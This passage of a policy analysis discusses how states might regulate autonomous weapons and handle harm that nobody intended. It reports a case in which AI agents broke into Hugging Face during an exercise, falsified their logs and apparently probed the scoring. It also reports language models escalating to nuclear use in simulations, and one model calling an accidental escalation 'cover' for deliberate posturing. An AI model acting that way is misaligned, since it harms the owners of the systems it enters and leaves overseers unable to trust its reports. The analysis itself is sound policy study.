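In 1996 CCW parties agreed on numerical performance limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. The limits are in Amended Protocol II, the convention's revised rules on mines. No more than 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, for example when its battery runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

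If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, at most 1,000 may remain intact after a month and at most 10 may still work after four months. If the self-destruct mechanism fails in the full 1,000, the backup may fail in at most 1% of those mines.

Engineers can test both figures. By the earlier formula, 29 mines tested without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 10 per cent fail to self-destruct, and about 3,000 would show that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

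States could write a similar rule for autonomous weapons, requiring, for example, that no more than one munition in 1,000 can still attack an hour after its mission ends. A shut-off timer works much the same on a test range as in a war, and a manufacturer could demonstrate it to foreign observers without revealing how the weapon recognises targets.

A limit on mistaken attacks would be much harder to agree on. A rule allowing one mistake per 10,000 civilian vehicles would mean little unless it specified the vehicles, the weather and the enemy's efforts to confuse the weapon. States would need standard test conditions, but developers could then train their models to pass the test. The mines protocol is therefore a poor precedent for rules on recognising targets, though it is a good one for rules on switching weapons off.

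Performance limits may not satisfy everyone for long, though. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines came only a year after these figures, and states negotiated it outside the CCW.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Willing states could take the same route with autonomous weapons and negotiate a ban on those that target people, which would not require Russia's consent. According to Stern, Stop Killer Robots called the CCW a dead end after the 2021 conference and suggested that a group of willing states go first and put pressure on the others. More recently, the campaign pointed to the convention's long-standing difficulty in reaching consensus on bold action.

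South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate in November but warned against moving the talks, because separate forums could deepen divisions. South Korea made a similar argument. The mine ban's record partly supports both sides. It has given most countries a clear standard but has not bound the United States, Russia or China, which never joined. Several European members have recently left it in response to Russian threats, as Al-Monitor (2026) notes.

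Those withdrawals are a serious warning for a treaty on autonomous weapons. A country that gives up a weapon while a hostile neighbour keeps it may change its mind when war seems likely. Drones that keep working under jamming are probably more valuable to a modern army than mines were in 1997, so countries would be more tempted to stay out of the treaty or leave it.

### General Assembly resolutions

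In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC statement that Anews quotes. At least 35 of them are not parties to the CCW, which has only 128 parties. They may attend the Geneva talks as observers but have no part in the decision.

A General Assembly resolution is not binding, so its usefulness depends on what the Assembly does next. The Assembly decides by vote and can therefore adopt a text that was blocked in a forum requiring consensus. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales, at the conference convened to adopt it. The Assembly then adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3.

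Four years later a conference convened by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably fare somewhere between the two. Major military powers oppose one, as they opposed the nuclear ban, but a two-tier treaty would let them keep many of the systems they already use, including ships' guns that shoot down missiles.

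### Political declarations

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Its non-binding commitments cover legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first two REAIM summits on responsible military AI, held in the Netherlands in 2023 and South Korea in 2024, also produced voluntary principles and included companies and researchers.

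One clear advantage of these documents over the CCW talks is that they deal with military AI in general, so they can cover decision-support software. Maven and Lavender only propose targets, so they fall outside the expert group's characterisation, and even a strict protocol based on it would not apply to them. A government worried about reviewers having 20 seconds per target would have to raise the issue in another forum or add it to the agenda in Geneva.

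A political declaration is quick to join and easy to update, but a government can ignore it without breaking the law. The American commitments depend largely on domestic policy, which the Pentagon is now revising to deploy AI faster.

States can work in more than one forum at once. A declaration can set standards for decision support while the CCW works on weapons. The possibility of an Assembly vote may also make governments in Geneva more willing to compromise before 2028, though it will put less pressure on a government that would be content to stay out of any treaty the Assembly adopted.

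## Responding to threats that have no human intent behind them

Whatever states agree in Geneva, a ship's captain may one day face a machine that is about to cause serious harm without anyone having ordered it to. The three existing tools for dealing with such dangers (rules of engagement, deterrence and crisis signaling between governments) all assume human intent on the other side.

### An uncrewed boat closes on a warship

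Rules of engagement let a unit defend itself against a hostile act, meaning a use of force against it. They also let it respond to hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force, so a captain doesn't have to wait for the first shot. Captains infer intent from a vessel's speed, heading and weapons, and from how it responds to warnings.

Suppose an uncrewed boat approaches a warship from the starboard side. It is 8 kilometres away and closing at 20 metres a second. The ship's guns have to open fire before the boat is within 2 kilometres, so the captain has 300 seconds to decide. The boat's owner may have ordered it to attack, or it may have a fault such as a jammed rudder. It may also be following the international collision regulations. When two powered vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side must give way, and the other must hold its course and speed. Here the warship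 must give way, so a correctly programmed boat will hold its course and speed.

All three look the same on radar, and radio calls may not tell them apart. A crew that ignores repeated calls gives the captain some evidence of hostility, though the *Vincennes* crew drew the wrong conclusion from the pilots' silence. An uncrewed boat may be silent because its designers gave it no way to answer.

The captain can learn more by turning away. A boat following the navigation rule should continue straight, while an attacking boat will turn to follow the ship. The table uses invented figures for 100 such approaches.

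| Cause of the approach | At first | Still closing after one turn | Still closing after two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to attack | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fault | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Navigation rule | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| Share that are attacks | 5% | 42% | 71% |

After two turns the captain can reasonably infer an attack, but has a 29 per cent chance of being wrong about the intention. That hardly matters for the decision to fire, because the two faulty boats still closing will also hit the ship. It makes more sense to ask whether the boat will cause serious harm unless stopped. Most of the evidence captains already use is relevant to that question, and rules of engagement for uncrewed craft could include it explicitly.

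Such a rule would lead captains to sink some harmless boats. That is less serious than shooting down a harmless airliner, provided the captain is reasonably sure the boat is empty. But some boats can sail with or without a crew, and an owner may treat the sinking as an attack.

### Self-defence against an attack nobody ordered

Governments face a stricter test than captains. The UN Charter preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". When the International Court of Justice ruled in 2003 on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it considered, among other things, whether Iran had laid a mine "with the specific intention of harming" a particular ship. Lawyers disagree about whether this made intention a general requirement. If it did, a state that loses thirty sailors to a faulty boat has not suffered an armed attack.

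The ship was surely entitled to stop the boat from hitting it, so the requirement makes more sense as a limit on what the government does afterwards. Sinking the boat ends the danger. Bombing its home port an hour later is self-defence only if it is necessary to stop further attacks, and if nobody ordered the first attack, there may be no others to stop. A shared fault is an exception, since if an owner has 40 boats running the same software, the other 39 may also be dangerous. But the owner can usually recall them, so the victim should ask the owner to do so before using force.

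The same judgment described the requirement of necessity as "strict and objective". On that view, a government that bombs the port because it honestly but wrongly believes someone ordered the attack has broken the law. Waiting for proof is also risky, because a real attack may be the first of several. A government can reduce that risk by moving its ships and putting its defences on alert while it investigates. It can do both without knowing what the owner intended.

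### Deterring the owner and stopping the machine

Deterrence by punishment is the threat of retaliation that would do an attacker more harm than the attack is worth. It works only on someone who understands the threat, believes it and fears the harm. An autonomous boat on its way to a target cannot feel fear. A language model can write a sensible paragraph about a threat, but retaliation that destroys its owner's port does not harm the model.

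*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND study by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), addresses this problem. According to the summary reprinted by DefenceTalk, deterrence used to consist largely of people trying to understand other people, but now involves other kinds of understanding too. For example, an admiral may have to predict how an enemy's software will react to a warning shot.

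A threat of punishment can still influence the owner before launch. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 3 to 1 per cent. If victims manage to identify the owner half the time, the penalty has to be above $200 million before the safeguard pays for itself:

2 million / (0.02 × 0.5) = 200 million

If victims could always identify the owner, $100 million would be enough. Better identification can therefore do the same work as a harsher penalty.

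Harsh penalties can discourage owners from reporting a machine that goes astray. An owner who expects to pay $200 million has a reason to keep quiet, which would leave the people in the machine's path without warning. A lower penalty for owners who report at once would reduce this problem.

A government that excused every malfunction would invite its enemies to attack and then claim that their systems had failed. It could instead demand compensation whatever the cause, and retaliate militarily only when it has evidence that someone ordered the attack.

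Deterrence by denial aims to convince an attacker that an attack will fail, but the defences it relies on also work against machines that cannot be deterred. A harbour barrier stops a boat whether someone sent it to attack or its steering failed, and a well-segmented computer network limits the damage from any intruder. States facing autonomous threats therefore have good reason to spend more on defence relative to punishment. But they must pay for constant protection wherever an attack could occur, and some targets, such as ships at sea, cannot shelter behind fixed barriers. The fastest defences are also automatic, so two sides' machines may react to each other.

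### Wargames with human players

Wong and colleagues studied that danger in a wargame. Human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended. To signal resolve, some players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, which is a poor signal because an opponent usually can't see the setting. One game can show how such escalation happens, but not how often it would. Wong and colleagues recommended more games and an assessment of each new system's potential to escalate a conflict.

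CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that used a stronger design, a randomised trial that varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The variation had no observable effect on their strategy. Players combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other instruments in much the same way whatever they knew. The CSIS games tested what people do when they are unsure how much AI the other side has, while the trouble in the RAND game came from what the machines did, so the two results don't contradict each other.

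Using machines may also calm a crisis, since a state that loses a drone has no dead crew to avenge. In 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing perhaps 150 people would be disproportionate. A state would probably not show the same restraint if a machine killed thirty of its sailors.

### Simulations with language models

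Researchers can run many more games if software plays every side. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for simulated countries, while another model worked out the consequences. Some scenarios began with an invasion or a cyberattack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models showed statistically significant escalation at the start. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalating ones, but most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

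In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set up a more elaborate contest in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

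At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached the threat of a strategic nuclear strike. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which include threats and displays as well as attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

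Payne also built in accidents by having the program occasionally replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one. That model knew the change was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme and the program raised it to the maximum. In the third, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war.

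Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. Claude, for example, wrote that if its rival didn't know an escalation was accidental, the escalation might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing. Government officials could be similarly tempted to hide an accident if their drone strayed into a rival's airspace and the rival backed off.

#### Why these are not forecasts

Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The games had winners, and some scenarios told the players that an opportunity might not come again. Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. But the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other features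 of those scenarios.

The accident figures are even weaker evidence about the real world, because Payne's program caused the accidents. An accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. Games averaged about 31 moves, so a chance of roughly 6 per cent per move would produce that figure. No one knows the accident rate for real navies.

The sample is also small, given how much models' decisions can vary. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers changed models' decisions by rewording a crisis prompt or running it again. Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show that people would have done better under the same rules. According to Payne, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario and found the models significantly more aggressive.

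Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, concede that how far such simulations apply outside the laboratory is debatable, but still infer that general-purpose models don't automatically become restrained when the stakes are high. That modest conclusion seems right and is useful to a headquarters that consults a model in a crisis. Staff could ask the model the same question in several wordings, with and without a deadline, and distrust any recommendation that keeps changing.

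### Software agents in other people's systems

The clearest recent cases of harm that no person intended involve software agents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They also falsified logs of their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

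METR, a research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face case, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to find out how the exercise was scored. OpenAI had set up the exercise, but published accounts don't suggest that anyone there wanted the agents to attack an outside company.

Hugging Face couldn't have known that no human intended the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack began on 11 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until the 20th. If the agents had entered a military network during a crisis, a government might have spent those nine days blaming a foreign state.

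#### An act of the United States?

A private company's conduct does not normally count as the conduct of its state. It would if American officials had directed the agents or later adopted their actions as their own, but the published accounts describe neither. The agents' American origin therefore gives Australia no claim against the United States.

Australia could instead argue that the United States failed to control a known danger. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. States disagree about how far this binds them in cyberspace. The argument is also weak for a first incident, because officials may have had no warning. It gets stronger after each incident, because a government that knows about the Hugging Face break-in would struggle to claim that the next such escape was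 unforeseeable.

#### A crime without a criminal

The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime, requires its parties, including the United States and Australia, to outlaw unauthorised access "when committed intentionally". An agent is not a legal person, and the staff who designed the exercise may not have intended to enter anyone else's system. The break-in could therefore look exactly like a crime even though no person had committed one. An employee who noticed it and let it continue would find it much harder to deny intent.

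#### A breach of a duty of care

Negligence fits these cases better because a claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted the result. A court would ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether it took reasonable precautions. A developer that tests what its agents can break into can foresee that they might break into the wrong system. It is harder to say what precautions were reasonable, because an agent may get past even careful barriers. The fact that OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents would be relevant evidence about its monitoring.

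Compensation depends on showing a loss. Hugging Face could count the hours its engineers spent on repairs, but a patient whose record an agent opened may have no measurable financial loss. A regulator that could fine a company for poor precautions without proof of damage would cover more of these cases.

### Marking, precautions and notification

A register of uncrewed craft could help the captain directly. Each boat would broadcast a code that identifies it as uncrewed and gives its owner and a contact, so the captain could call the owner within the 300 seconds. Registration would also raise the chance of identifying the owner afterwards, which by the earlier calculation is worth as much as doubling the penalty. But warships at war switch off their transponders and an attacker can broadcast a false code, so a code should never count as proof that a boat is harmless.

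Software agents could carry similar credentials. An agent that falsifies logs might also discard its credentials, so developers would have to keep their own records where the agents cannot alter them.

Precautions by developers and operators matter most for machines that nobody can contact. ARI, an American AI policy group, argues that the risk of escalation is highest where people cannot recall a machine's actions. It wants Congress to require contractors to document a system's known failures before winning a contract, and to give operators at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. The five-second minimum would be some improvement, but it is a quarter of the time that officers reportedly spent on each of Lavender's targets, and it would not help once a machine has lost contact with its operators.

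A simpler precaution would be for a navy to publish what its uncrewed boats do when they lose contact with their operators. If they all stopped their engines and showed a particular light, a foreign captain would know that a boat still approaching at full speed had not simply lost contact. An enemy could stop such boats by jamming their links, so a navy might use this setting only on peacetime patrols.

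Notification means that the owner tells those in danger what has gone wrong. The difficult part is deciding when to alert them. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, suggested to VOA that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could produce more minor alerts than officials can handle, and Chan's would not be met until serious harm had already occurred. A workable rule might require an alert for any agent that is still out of its owner's control, even if it has done no damage yet.

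Governments also cannot share information they don't have. Triolo points out that both countries would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. But in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself had nothing to report for several days.

### An incidents agreement for machines

Navies have dealt with a similar problem. During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships to keep clear of each other, forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side, and set up signals for announcing manoeuvres. The navies also exchanged information about incidents and met every year to review them.

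The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the behaviour that captains were most likely to mistake for an attack, without limiting weapons or requiring anyone to prove intent. That makes it a good model for autonomous craft. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American researchers on autonomous weapons, proposed a version for them in 2021. Such an agreement could set a minimum distance between uncrewed boats and foreign warships, ban high-speed runs towards them, and establish a common signal to show that a boat has lost contact with its operators.

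Compliance with a rule about keeping distance would be much easier to check than compliance with a treaty on what a weapon's software may do, because a radar track shows whether a boat kept its distance and inspectors never need to see its code. Machines may also follow such rules more consistently than proud young captains do. But a rival could exploit that consistency. If boats always keep 500 metres away, a rival could clear a whole strait of them by steering towards them.

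Breaking Defense reports on a wargame about encounters with Chinese uncrewed craft, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. The centre's report calls the current rules for sea and air inadequate, ambiguous or inapplicable to such craft. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China refused to, or agreed and then ignored them. This makes sense because one side can reduce the number of dangerous encounters by operating its own boats more safely. The same reasoning does not apply to an arms race, where a state that gives up a weapon alone may lose a war.

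Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, examine a later example, the US-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. They conclude that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides find them useful. But China suspended the maritime talks in 2022 after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024, which suggests that such a forum may be unavailable when relations are bad and a misunderstanding is most likely.

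### The US-China channel

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States calls these "SI incidents" and China calls them "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, so the difference is probably just branding.

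On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether the channel covers incidents involving military machines. The experts who spoke to VOA mostly discussed software, so a stray uncrewed boat might be left to the navies' existing contacts, or no channel might cover it.

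Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

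Even if both sides honour it, the understanding Bessent describes would not cover the boat, because a single craft closing on a ship is not a major military operation and a fault happens without anyone ordering it. A call between capitals also could not reach the captain within 300 seconds. The channel could be more useful over the following hours, while each government decides how to respond.

To resolve a threat that nobody intended, each side has to believe the other's messages. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China said it was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course, American officials said it was spying, and a US fighter shot it down. China's defence minister then declined a call from his American counterpart. A bare claim that nobody meant harm is easy to make, so a state planning an attack would make it too.

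A government that says it did not order its autonomous boat to attack can make the claim more credible by giving something up. It could halt the rest of the fleet, hand over the boat's logs or give the other side permission to destroy the boat. A government that had ordered the attack would be unlikely to give that permission while the boat was still on its way.
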